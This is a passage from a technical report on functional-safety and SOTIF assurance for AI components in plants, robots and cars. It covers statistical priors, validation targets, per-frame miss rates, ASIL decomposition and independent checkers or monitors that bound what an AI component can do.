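Dong and colleagues' method calculates a prior for a classifier by dividing the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, it estimates how often inputs fall there in use and how often the classifier is wrong on random inputs from that cell. Multiplying the two estimates for each cell and adding up the products gives the overall probability of misclassification. The cells are small enough that all the inputs in one should have the same correct label, so one labelled example is enough to check the classifier on many variations of it.

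They tried the method on three artificial datasets, in which each input is a point in a square.

| Dataset | Error rate on test data | Estimated misclassification probability | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

Every upper bound is below the test error rate, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers being very stable under small changes to their inputs. But if the test points represent actual use, the test error rate estimates the same probability as the bound, and an upper bound far below it is not conservative.

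One likely cause is how the method treats cells that contain no labelled data. It takes the classifier's own majority answer in each of these cells as correct, so a region where the classifier is consistently wrong would look almost perfect. Dong and colleagues recognise this weakness and suggest that people could label more of these cells.

Images have too many possible cells to check every one, so the method compresses the images to a few features to estimate how common each kind is, then checks a random sample of cells. Dong and colleagues applied this to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and to a small wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. For the robot, they also trained a detector to resist small disturbances in the image, and its average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that losing precision to gain robustness can make a detector less reliable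 overall.

The method makes explicit what a prior for a vision model depends on, which is an advantage over asking experts for a number. But it relies on seven assumptions, including that the data represent actual use. An assessor should not base a high θ on the method's bounds until they agree better with ordinary test results.

### Arguing that a new version is no worse

IEC 61508 restricts proven-in-use records to the same version of a component. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) find this understandable but argue that the record of a slightly different version is still relevant. They combine that record with a stated confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

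Zhao and colleagues analysed such a case, in which a car's old version had completed 69 million miles without a death, just enough to claim with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The table shows how many further miles the new version needs for the same claim. The last column gives results from their formula for a pressure agent whose old version passed 830 tests, with a bound of 10⁻³.

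| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further clean runs of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 240 |
| 80% | 170 million | 2,190 |
| Old record ignored, new 90% prior | 69 million | 830 |

With 80% confidence, using the old record takes more testing than ignoring it. However, the comparison is misleading because the last row is based on 90% confidence that the new version meets the strict target, while the improvement argument requires that confidence only for the old version. A developer who has evidence for both beliefs should use both. Salako and colleagues consider it unethical and dangerous to choose whichever set of beliefs gives the best result.

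The strength of the evidence that a new system is no worse than the old one depends heavily on what changed. If engineers add an independent monitor that can only close the valve, the new system should miss a demand only where the old one would have missed it too, which justifies very high confidence. Fixing a known fault justifies less confidence, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. A new prompt or a retrained model justifies even less, because it may fail on demands that the old version handled.

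The same reasoning applies to a change of environment. Suppose the tests include more sensor maintenance than the plant ever has, and the agent is known to fail more often during maintenance. Its failure probability at the plant should then be no higher than in the tests.

For the agent that changes every month, small doubts about each release add up. If each release has a 99% chance of being no worse than the one before, the chance that this holds for all 12 releases in a year is about 89%. The twelfth release would then need nearly 1,600 clean runs if the developer relied only on the original version's record. Retesting each release from scratch is simpler and takes little effort with simulated excursions.

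More evidence about the old version eventually stops helping. In one example from Salako and colleagues, with 95% confidence in the improvement, confidence in the new version peaked when the old version had about 500 million failure-free runs, then fell as the record grew longer. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was nearly perfect, and a sceptic could hold the stated beliefs and still suppose that the new version is bad in precisely that case.

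### Releasing a system in stages

Companies often start with a few units and add more as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues calculate how much further operation an accident-free record can justify at each stage, and call this amount the confidence horizon. If the assessor is 92% confident beforehand that the system has no dangerous faults, an accident-free record supports 95% confidence that the system will complete five times as much operation again without an accident. A fixed fleet of mine trucks that has run safely for two months could therefore continue for another ten.

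The horizon shrinks as the fleet grows, because more vehicles use it up faster. In one example, the horizon is ten years after five vehicles have run for two years. It drops to ten months when the factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

For a car on public roads, Bishop and colleagues replace the belief that the system has no faults with 80% confidence that its accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre. The difference is negligible in early testing, since 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 kilometres each would add only about 1% to the risk. A clean record supports 90% confidence that three times as much further driving will be accident-free. The company could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, and those nine could continue for another 4.3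 months. A single accident would remove all confidence under this method, which is reasonable so early in testing.

A similar plan for the pressure agent would proceed slowly, because twenty plants with 0.5 excursions each per year produce only ten a year. If the agent handled all ten, and the assessor had an equally strong prior, the assessor could be 90% confident that it would handle the next 30. That corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.0035 per excursion, which is 35 times the agent's share of the reactor trip's budget. Staged release can limit the harm while evidence accumulates, but in this case it cannot show that the agent meets its target.

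### Who would accept the result, and for what

Regulators differ in how they treat statistical evidence about design faults. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western civil aviation regulators do not ask for it and instead accept evidence of good development practice. The British nuclear regulator asks for evidence of "production excellence" together with independent measures to build confidence, including statistical testing. A nuclear assessor is therefore more likely to be receptive to a combined argument, though the regulator has usually applied this approach to systems with moderate reliability targets and other layers of protection.

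An assessor working to IEC 61508 could use a posterior confidence to judge whether the agent fits within the trip's failure budget. But that confidence is a belief about a failure probability, and neither IEC 61508 nor ISO 26262 has a rule for converting it into systematic capability or compliance with an ASIL. Salako and Muhammad likewise present such results as claims that complement process evidence.

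Process evidence used to justify θ must still meet the standard's requirements separately. Suppose the developer never checked the agent's instructions against the safety requirements, and experts therefore lowered θ from 0.9 to 0.7. The developer could restore the posterior confidence to 95% with 1,500 more clean runs, but the missing check would still prevent the agent from achieving SC 2.

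## Using quantitative targets for performance shortfalls in road vehicles

Measured failure rates apply more directly under ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), than under IEC 61508 or ISO 26262. A carmaker can set a limit on how often a function may cause harm, then use test results to argue that the car stays within it.

### A missed pedestrian without a fault

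Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothing crosses a wet road at night, and the car's detector does not report anyone. The camera works, the chip calculates correctly, and the code runs the neural network as its programmers intended. But the network was trained on very few images like this one, so its confidence score falls below the threshold for reporting a pedestrian. It would miss the same image again. ISO 26262 does not cover this miss because nothing has malfunctioned.

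Under ISO 21448, the network's weakness is a performance insufficiency, a limit on what the technology can do. The dark clothing on a wet road is the triggering condition that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. A specification can also be insufficient. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a car behind a lorry with sheets of ice on its roof. If the sensors can't detect the ice properly, the car may follow too closely. If the ice falls and the car swerves as specified, it may hit a vehicle in the next lane. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, explain that ISO 26262 concerns whether engineers have implemented the specified function correctly, while ISO 21448 concerns whether that function is safe enough.

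SOTIF analysis does not use ASILs. Analysts decide only whether a hazard is generally controllable and whether it can cause harm, without considering exposure. They can drop a hazard that is controllable or harmless if they document the evidence. For any other hazard, such as a missed pedestrian, they must set an acceptance criterion, which defines when the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

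ISO 21448 has no equivalent of the ASIL ratings. Putze and colleagues consider this a step backwards and object that the standard gives no reason for it. The objection matters less when the carmaker chooses a numerical criterion, because showing that a car meets it usually involves estimating exposure, controllability and severity anyway. But the standard also permits purely qualitative criteria, and nothing replaces the ratings when a carmaker uses those.

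### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

A carmaker can justify an acceptance criterion in several ways. One is a positive risk balance, where the function prevents more harm than it causes. Another is to show that the function is at least as safe as comparable systems already on the road.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains an example from the standard's annexes about unjustified emergency braking. The criterion requires such braking to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Dividing the total distance driven in a country each year by the annual number of these collisions gives the average distance between them. Suppose this is one million kilometres.

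The carmaker then derives a validation target, a value used to argue that the car meets the criterion. Here the target is a distance to drive without any unjustified braking. The zero-failure rule applies again and gives a target of about 3 million kilometres at 95% confidence.

This is stricter than necessary, because most unjustified braking doesn't end in a collision. The annex therefore lets the carmaker convert the limit on harm into a limit on the behaviour that may lead to it:

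tolerable rate of the behaviour = acceptable rate of harm ÷ (*E* × *C* × *S*)

*E* is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can cause harm, *C* is the probability that nobody then prevents the harm, and *S* is the probability that the result is severe enough to count. If another car is close behind in half of all cases, 20% of those drivers cannot stop in time, and every collision counts, the divisor is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. One unjustified braking per 100,000 kilometres is then tolerable, and the validation target falls to 300,000 kilometres.

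The tenfold reduction comes only from estimates about traffic and drivers. Putze and colleagues find three faults in the formula. Each probability should depend on all the earlier events, not only on the one before it. Several kinds of behaviour can cause the same harm, so they have to share the limit. And the probabilities may depend on the car itself. If this detector triggers false braking mainly in dense traffic, for example, another car will nearly always be close behind, and the target doubles to 600,000 kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues add that the formula leaves out the uncertainty in each estimate, so a careful developer would enter a pessimistic value for each of the three probabilities.

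These calculations appear only in the standard's informative annexes. Putze and colleagues point out that the binding text lets a carmaker evaluate every risk qualitatively. They also report that under German rules on automated cars, compliance with ISO 21448 is enough for a state-of-the-art safety assessment. Compliance therefore doesn't show that anyone has measured how often the detector misses pedestrians.

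### Splitting a missed detection into two rates

For missed objects, ISO 21448 has a different example, which originated in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020). The target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 kilometres. If the car meets fewer than 0.01 stationary objects per kilometre and misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them, the collision rate is below 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ per kilometre.

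The developer can support each of the two estimates with separate data. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95% confidence, because the chances of being wrong add up to no more than 5%.

The split reduces the driving required, but not the number of objects the car must encounter. Supporting the target directly takes 300,000 kilometres, in which a car would meet about 3,000 objects. Supporting the detection rate separately takes about 3,700 objects because the confidence level is higher, but the developer can collect those encounters on a test track or from recordings. The claim then depends on those encounters being as difficult as the ones on real roads.

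Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce test driving, including this one. Every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving, under which roughly the same amount of test driving is appropriate for level 3 cars as for level 2. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a level 3 system lets the driver look away from the road, whereas a level 2 system only assists a driver who keeps watching it. A driver who isn't watching will prevent fewer accidents, which raises *C* and lengthens the test.

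### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262's treatment of malfunctions and ISO 21448's treatment of insufficiencies to the AI elements of a car. It starts from the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis has assigned to the AI system. Hazard analysis is outside its scope, so it does not assign an ASIL or supply an acceptance criterion.

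Developers refine these into AI safety requirements that are specific enough to build and test against. According to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a BSI guide, each refined requirement must trace back to a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of insufficiency. The developer must also justify that the requirements are adequate, and tell the vehicle's developers if the AI system meets them for only part of its inputs. For example, a supplier whose detector works in clear weather but not in fog must disclose that limitation, not just report average performance.

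All this supports an assurance argument, the part of the safety case that deals with the AI elements. Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers its structure, including the categories of evidence, and clause 8.6 covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. Hawkins's example, a stop sign detector, needs both a numerical target for the model's accuracy and an argument that this target is high enough for the car. The other evidence includes checks on the datasets, a log of development decisions, and verification with data created by people who did not develop the model.

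ISO/PAS 8800 does not prescribe a process or a set of product characteristics that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. ISO considers such a prescription impossible because AI has so many applications and changes so quickly. The specification therefore sets no test count or accuracy score at which a detector is safe enough, and an assessor has to judge each project's argument on its merits.

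ISO is preparing a series of full international standards on the same subject. It received the proposal for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), which will define terms and concepts, on 3 March 2026. It registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), which will contain the general requirements, as a new project on 7 October. Later parts can add requirements for particular methods such as machine learning. Because the work is at an early stage, ISO/PAS 8800 will probably remain the main reference for several years.

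### From a vehicle-level target to a per-frame miss rate

Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles but gives no value. The guide derives this number from an analysis in line with ISO 26262. A SOTIF acceptance criterion is a better starting point because ISO 26262 does not cover nominal performance. The table shows the conversion with illustrative values.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
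|---|---|---|
| Acceptance criterion | One injury crash in 10 million miles because of a missed stop sign | 10⁻⁷ injury crashes per mile |
| Severity | Half of the collisions injure someone | 2 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per mile |
| Controllability | Other road users prevent 80% of the possible collisions | 10⁻⁶ dangerous encounters per mile |
| Exposure | Somebody is crossing at 10% of the missed signs | 10⁻⁵ missed signs per mile |
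| Number of signs | The car meets 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles | 10⁻⁴ misses per sign |
| Frames | The car has 12 frames in which to recognise a sign, and needs 6 detections | At most 11% of frames missed |

The fourth result corresponds to 0.01 missed signs per 1,000 miles, which is the kind of figure the guide leaves open. For the last step, the car overlooks a sign when the detector misses it in at least 7 of the 12 frames. If each frame is an independent trial with miss probability *p*, then

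probability of missing the sign = Σ C(12, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 7 to 12

Here C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* frames out of 12. With *p* = 0.11 the sum is about 9 × 10⁻⁵, just within the limit of 10⁻⁴.

Hawkins requires the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres. A 5% miss rate gives a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per sign, which is 200 times lower than this example requires.

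The guide also requires the detector to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position and to avoid false detections in more than 99% of frames without a sign. At ten frames a second, a 1% false detection rate would mean one false detection every ten seconds on average, which is tolerable only because the car does not act on one frame alone.

The guide then combines the three requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. For a single type of sign, this score is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of signs found). A detector that gives no false alarms but finds only 90% of the signs scores 0.90, so it would pass even though it misses twice as many signs as the 5% allowed. The developer should therefore also report the miss rate per frame, measured at the confidence setting that the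 car will use.

The same per-frame rate can be far less adequate for pedestrians. If someone steps out from between parked cars, the detector may have only three frames and need to detect the person in at least two of them. If it misses 5% of frames independently, the car would overlook the pedestrian about 0.7% of the time, roughly 15,000 times as often as it overlooks a stop sign.

### Where the chain is weakest

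Converting a per-sign target into a per-frame target treats correlated frames as independent. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, faces the same problem with an aircraft system that warns taxiing pilots about no-entry signs. The safety assessment permits 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation. With 12 images and 6 required detections, the formula gives a maximum miss rate of 12.4% per image, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%.

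Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting a requirement as long as nobody uses the assumption to verify the system. Pai reasons that random errors lie between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong. However, the stop sign example shows that the per-image limit is still not sufficient.

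| How the misses occur | Frames missed | Chance of missing a sign | Compared with the limit of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently in every frame | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 200 times lower |
| One sign in 1,000 missed in every frame, the rest independently | 5% | 0.001 | 10 times higher |
| 5% of signs missed in every frame, the others never | 5% | 0.05 | 500 times higher |

All three detectors meet the requirement of 95% of frames. The detector in the second row fails because of a few faded or overgrown signs that hardly affect its average.

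The developer therefore has to verify the per-sign limit directly. At 95% confidence, this takes about 30,000 approaches to different signs without missing any. Pai's requirements include limits per taxi operation and per image, and Pai calls for verification with realistic, dependent images. A system that passed both checks would be acceptable, but one that passed only the per-image check might not be.

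The dataset in the BSI guide is much too small for such a check. It has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, with a fifth of the images reserved for internal testing. If every type had the same number of images, about 240 test images would show stop signs. If those images were independent and produced no more than six misses, they could support the 5% limit per frame at 95% confidence, but they would be far too few to support 10⁻⁴ per sign.

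### Meeting the target in rain or at a distance

ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate how the system responds to triggering conditions. Patel and Jung (2026) say in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that the standard's missed-detection example assumes a single environment and does not cover other environments.

Patel and Jung studied detectors that find cars with laser sensors (LiDAR). Such a detector can meet a target for false detections by rejecting the detections it is least certain about. Patel and Jung chose the rejection threshold with data from one condition, such as clear weather, and tested it in another, such as rain. The test can show that the detector meets the target in the new condition, show that it does not, or be inconclusive.

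When the researchers treated every frame as independent, some thresholds failed after a move to longer distances, to rain, or to another dataset and its detector. When they counted whole recorded sequences instead, neither of the two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, had enough sequences to show that a detector met any target or that any threshold failed. A developer who used these datasets to claim that a target holds in rain would be wrongly counting frames as independent.

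A common measure of how well uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones did not fall in rain, even where the threshold no longer met its target. This measure therefore cannot replace testing whether the threshold meets its target.

Patel and Jung also show that a detector can meet a target by reporting fewer objects. Their target limits the average share of wrong detections per frame, and a frame without any accepted detections counts as zero, so a detector that reports nothing would always pass. After a change of condition, the thresholds that met the target also rejected most of the correct detections. In a pedestrian detector, this would reduce false braking but increase the number of missed pedestrians, so a carmaker needs to set limits on both and test them at the same threshold.

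Developers often create artificial images of bad weather when real ones are scarce. In the BSI guide, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to 0.5 on a scale of artificial haze. Hawkins wants evidence that the detector is at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The haze test can contribute to that evidence, but the developer still has to compare the artificial haze with real fog and measure how well drivers do.

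### Why the ASIL stays the same

Meeting a SOTIF target does not change an ASIL or remove any of the work that ISO 26262 requires. Hawkins reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to fulfil ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults. The stop sign example assumes that developers deal with these faults elsewhere.

Carmakers need both ISO 26262 analysis and SOTIF evidence because they address different failures. Suppose a detector handles 30,000 recorded approaches without error on a test computer. In the car, a software fault occasionally freezes the camera image for two seconds, and the detector keeps analysing an empty road. Tests on these recordings cannot reveal this fault, but an ISO 26262 analysis of the camera's data path should, and engineers can then add a check that each image is new. That check does not help when the network misses a pedestrian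 in dark clothing in a new image. The carmaker needs SOTIF evidence for that risk, even if the computer and its software meet every requirement of ASIL D.

The next edition of ISO 26262, the third, is unlikely to change this division. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) still excludes nominal performance from its scope and keeps the proven-in-use argument. The ballot on the draft opened on 14 October 2026 and runs until early January 2027. The 2018 edition applies until ISO publishes the new one.

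## Relying on an independent safety function instead of the AI component

If an AI component can't meet a SIL or ASIL, designers can often assign the integrity requirement to a separately developed conventional function that enforces a safe limit whatever the AI component does. The reactor with the set-point agent already works this way, because its trip stops the feed whether or not the agent made a mistake.

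### Limits that hold whatever the AI decides

Machine builders used this arrangement long before AI. An interlock that stops a blade when someone opens the cover works the same way whether a person, a timer or a language model started the blade. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) describes two similar functions for robots that work near people. A safety-rated monitored stop keeps the robot powered but motionless while a person is in the shared workspace. Power and force limiting restricts how hard the robot can push, so a collision does less harm.

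Suppose a conventional drive controller never lets a robot arm exceed 0.25 metres per second, and the arm stops within 0.4 seconds after someone crosses a light barrier. The arm then travels at most 10 centimetres before stopping, even if the AI model plans the worst possible path. The designers add the distance a person can walk in 0.4 seconds to work out how far from the arm to put the barrier, and they can do this without knowing how accurate the model is.

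The function also has to act in time. Microchip's *Rationale* describes the process safety time as the time between a dangerous failure and when the process would become dangerous without intervention. Detecting the problem, deciding and stopping must all fit within this time.

The process industry standard IEC 61511 allows an ordinary control system and a safety system to exchange operating information (IEC, 2003), but an AI agent must not be able to edit the safety system's trip settings. The safety system normally holds the plant in the safe state until someone resets it, and the agent should not be able to do so.

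### A checker and a fallback

The driving monitor that Salako and Muhammad studied is part of a Doer/Checker/Fallback architecture. The doer is the main driving software, which typically uses machine learning. The checker, which includes the monitor, examines each proposed manoeuvre and the results that led to it. A selector then passes the proposal to the steering and brakes, rejects it, or switches to a simpler fallback that brings the car to a state of minimal risk. The integrity requirement applies to the checker, selector and fallback together, because a correct alarm is useless if the selector doesn't switch.

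Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a safety monitor into an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. For a pedestrian detector, these guards might check for fog, a frozen camera image and implausible detections.

A checker can also cause accidents. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, points out that a safety function may fail to operate, operate ineffectively, or operate at the wrong time or in the wrong way. The last type of failure adds a risk that did not exist before. Designers therefore need a limit on false alarms as well as on missed errors.

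### How ISO 26262 splits a requirement

ASIL decomposition splits a safety requirement into redundant requirements for separate elements, and these requirements may have lower ASILs than the original. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers decomposition in Part 9, along with the analysis of dependent failures. Microchip lists the permitted splits. In a label such as ASIL B(D), the letter in brackets is the original ASIL.

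| Original ASIL | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | D(D) + QM(D), C(D) + A(D), or B(D) + B(D) |
| C | C(C) + QM(C), or B(C) + A(C) |
| B | B(B) + QM(B), or A(B) + A(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

Suppose a neural network proposes steering angles, and the requirement to prevent unintended steering is rated ASIL D. A conventional limiter caps the angle and how fast it can change. If the limiter alone can prevent dangerous steering, it can take D(D) and the network QM(D). The limiter must then still meet ASIL D, but the network needs no ASIL. Any other split would give the network an ASIL. With B(D) + B(D), for example, it would have to satisfy ASIL B.

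According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), each redundant requirement must be able to achieve the safety goal independently. If the elements are not sufficiently independent, both requirements inherit the original ASIL, so the network and the limiter would both need ASIL D.

Decomposition does not relax the hardware targets either. FS Micro's *Article #56*, a consultancy's answer to a reader's question, considers a microcontroller with a QM(D) requirement. The developer has no ASIL requirements for systematic failures but must still meet the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures. The PMHF limit for the steering system therefore stays at 10⁻⁸ per hour.

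### What IEC 61508 credits to a combination

IEC 61508 starts from individual elements, and combining two of them can raise their systematic capability by one level, for example from SC 1 to SC 2. Clause 7.4.3 of Part 2, quoted in Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity*, sets the conditions. A systematic fault in one element must not cause the safety function to fail unless a second systematic fault occurs in the other. The designers must also show through a common cause analysis that the two elements are sufficiently independent for the SIL in question.

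Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, explains that the lowest systematic capability (SC) among combined elements limits the SC of the combination. An SC 1 element combined with an SC 2 element supports SC 2, and three SC 2 elements support only SC 3. Microchip adds that an element may contribute to an increase in SC only once, so designers cannot build SC 3 from pairs of SC 1 elements.

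The rule applies only to elements with at least SC 1, which an agent with no route to systematic capability doesn't have. Two unrated agents that check each other therefore have no systematic capability to combine. For a SIL 2 function, the conventional part must itself have SC 2, because the agent contributes nothing. The split into D(D) and QM(D) has the same outcome.

Kenexis doubts the rule even for conventional devices and disagrees with experts who say that systematic failures become unlikely when the devices are diverse. The doubt is reasonable, because two differently built devices can still follow the same wrong specification.

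### Errors that also defeat the checker

The benefit of a checker depends on how often it misses the errors the AI component actually makes. Suppose an AI component makes 0.01 dangerous errors an hour and the checker misses 1 in 1,000. If the two fail independently, 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ dangerous errors an hour get through, or about one every 11 years.

Now suppose that a share *c* of the errors has a cause that also defeats the checker, such as glare that blinds both. With λ for the AI component's error rate and *m* for the share of the other errors that the checker misses, the remaining rate is

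λ × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*]

| Errors that also defeat the checker | Dangerous errors that get through, per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 years |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 year |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 weeks |

At 5%, a better checker of the same kind hardly helps. Even if *m* fell to one in a million, 5 × 10⁻⁴ errors an hour would still get through.

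The calculation covers errors that a working checker doesn't recognise, but not failures of the checker itself. When the AI component makes an error every 100 hours on average, the checker's PFH adds directly to the total. A PFH of 10⁻⁷ would make almost no difference here, so a checker with excellent hardware can still leave most of the risk in place.

People who draw fault trees easily overlook such shared causes. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance) reports evidence that analysts tend to believe that events they have drawn separately are independent, even where observation would find a correlation. For process plants, IEC tells assessors to consider diversity, physical separation and shared causes, including, for example, whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors.

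Rausand, a reliability specialist at the Norwegian university NTNU, considers a protection layer independent only if it has no potential for common cause failure with any other claimed layer. IEC requires only that such failures be sufficiently unlikely compared with the integrity needed. IEC's requirement is more practical because two systems at one plant nearly always share a maintenance team or a power supply, but it means designers must estimate *c*.

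### Where data on the AI component still count

Analysts need reliability data on the AI component to estimate λ, the demand rate on the checker. They can get a first estimate from the number of interventions per hour, after removing false alarms and adding the errors the checker missed.

Estimating the share of errors the checker misses is harder, because its log doesn't contain them. Someone has to find them another way, such as by comparing recordings with a more accurate sensor. To show at 95% confidence that the checker misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 errors, the developer needs about 3,000 real errors, and the checker must catch all of them. At 0.01 errors an hour, collecting that many takes 300,000 hours. Injecting artificial errors is much faster, but it has the same gaps in coverage as other simulated tests.

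A more accurate AI component doesn't necessarily make the system safer. Suppose retraining cuts its errors from 0.01 to 0.001 an hour, but the checker would have caught every error that retraining removes. The checker still misses 0.0005 errors an hour, which is now half of the AI component's errors instead of 5%. A developer who updates the model therefore has to measure that share again.

### The FAME monitor

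Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector. They used a method called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), in which engineers write a safety rule in mathematical notation and a program turns it into monitoring software. Their rule required any object within 30 metres that was classified as a pedestrian to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

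The detector, YOLOv4, ran in the driving simulator CARLA on 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. It failed without warning in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, glare made a pedestrian disappear from the detector's output for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor raised an alarm because the pedestrian had been tracked nearby and had not left the area.

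The monitor missed two of 31 failures, so its true miss rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios, for which Yang and Wang give an upper limit of 3.6% per scenario. If a scenario represents a minute of driving, a false alarm rate at that limit would mean about two false alarms an hour, far too many for emergency braking.

In both missed cases, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang attribute this to a gap in the rule and propose a new one that forbids labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. But a car on the road has no access to the true label, so checking the new rule would require a second way of recognising pedestrians, which is the problem the monitor was meant to avoid. The monitor would also have nothing to check if the detector never reported the pedestrian.

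The study measured how well the monitor detects failures in one simulated setting, but did not test whether the car would then stop safely. Yang and Wang argue for a "certifiable pathway" under ISO 26262, but one part of their argument is wrong. They propose pairing an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to a lower level, such as ASIL B. When ASIL D is split between the two, ISO 26262 allows an ASIL B monitor only if the AI component also satisfies ASIL B. If the AI component is QM, the monitor needs ASIL D and must be able to achieve the safety goal without relying on the detector's reports.

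### An envelope for an AI-controlled robot

Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a project for Hitachi that ran from August 2024 to March 2025. A simulated robot arm had to move a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker who entered the area in various ways. The researchers trained the arm's motion planner by trial and error, listed the risks of such training, and chose measures against them. Together these measures form an "AI Safety Envelope" that protects, monitors and checks the planner during operation.

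Across 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure raised the share that ended safely, and combining all of them raised it more than any single measure did. The envelope also intervened when the planner would have finished safely by itself, so the robot completed fewer tasks. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable, but its project page has no figures for the safety gain or the productivity loss.

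The English version of Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* goes further, saying that the envelope enables the use of AI functions in safety-critical applications. The simulations don't establish this. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, they would support only an upper bound of 0.0003 accidents per scenario. For a robot that performs one such task a minute, that is 0.018 an hour, or 1,800 times the upper limit of the SIL 1 band. In *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*, Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) more cautiously describe their results as "paving the way" for such use.

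The envelope would be more useful as a layer that acts before a conventional safety function than as a replacement for one. A safety-rated monitored stop could meet the integrity requirement, while the envelope keeps the robot away from people so that the stop has to act less often. However, the robot then can't move while someone is in the shared workspace, and working alongside people is often the reason for using AI.

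### Hazards that resist this approach

Nobody can write down a simple limit for recognising pedestrians, but an independent safety function can sometimes check something easier. A radar can check for any solid object within the stopping distance without recognising what it is, though the car may then also brake for an empty box. If an AI agent writes maintenance instructions, no conventional program can reliably pick out a dangerous sentence, so the protection has to come later, for example from an interlock that keeps a hatch shut while the pipe behind it is under pressure.

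A press can stop at once, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't do so safely. Yang and Wang suggest switching to a simple backup controller or continuing at lower speed. Whatever controls the car after the switch has to meet the integrity requirement until the car reaches a safe place. Stopping can be a problem in plants too. The IEC requires engineers to identify states that are safe one at a time but dangerous together, such as several vessels releasing gas to the same flare. Checkers could create this situation if they shut down a dozen agent-controlled vessels at the same moment.

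IEC warns that when control and protection share a device, its failure can cause a demand and disable the response at the same time. Suppose the reactor's agent and trip share a pressure sensor that gets stuck at a low reading once in a million hours, or about 0.0088 times a year. When it does, the agent lets the pressure rise and the trip does not activate. The relief valve prevents 99% of the ruptures, leaving 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is almost nine times what the company tolerates. IEC accepts such sharing only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable, which it would not be here.

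If a second neural network or language model checks the first and makes the final decision, it must meet the integrity requirement and needs all the evidence that the first model lacked. The two models may also fail together, because networks trained on similar images tend to perform poorly on the same inputs, such as pedestrians in dark clothing.

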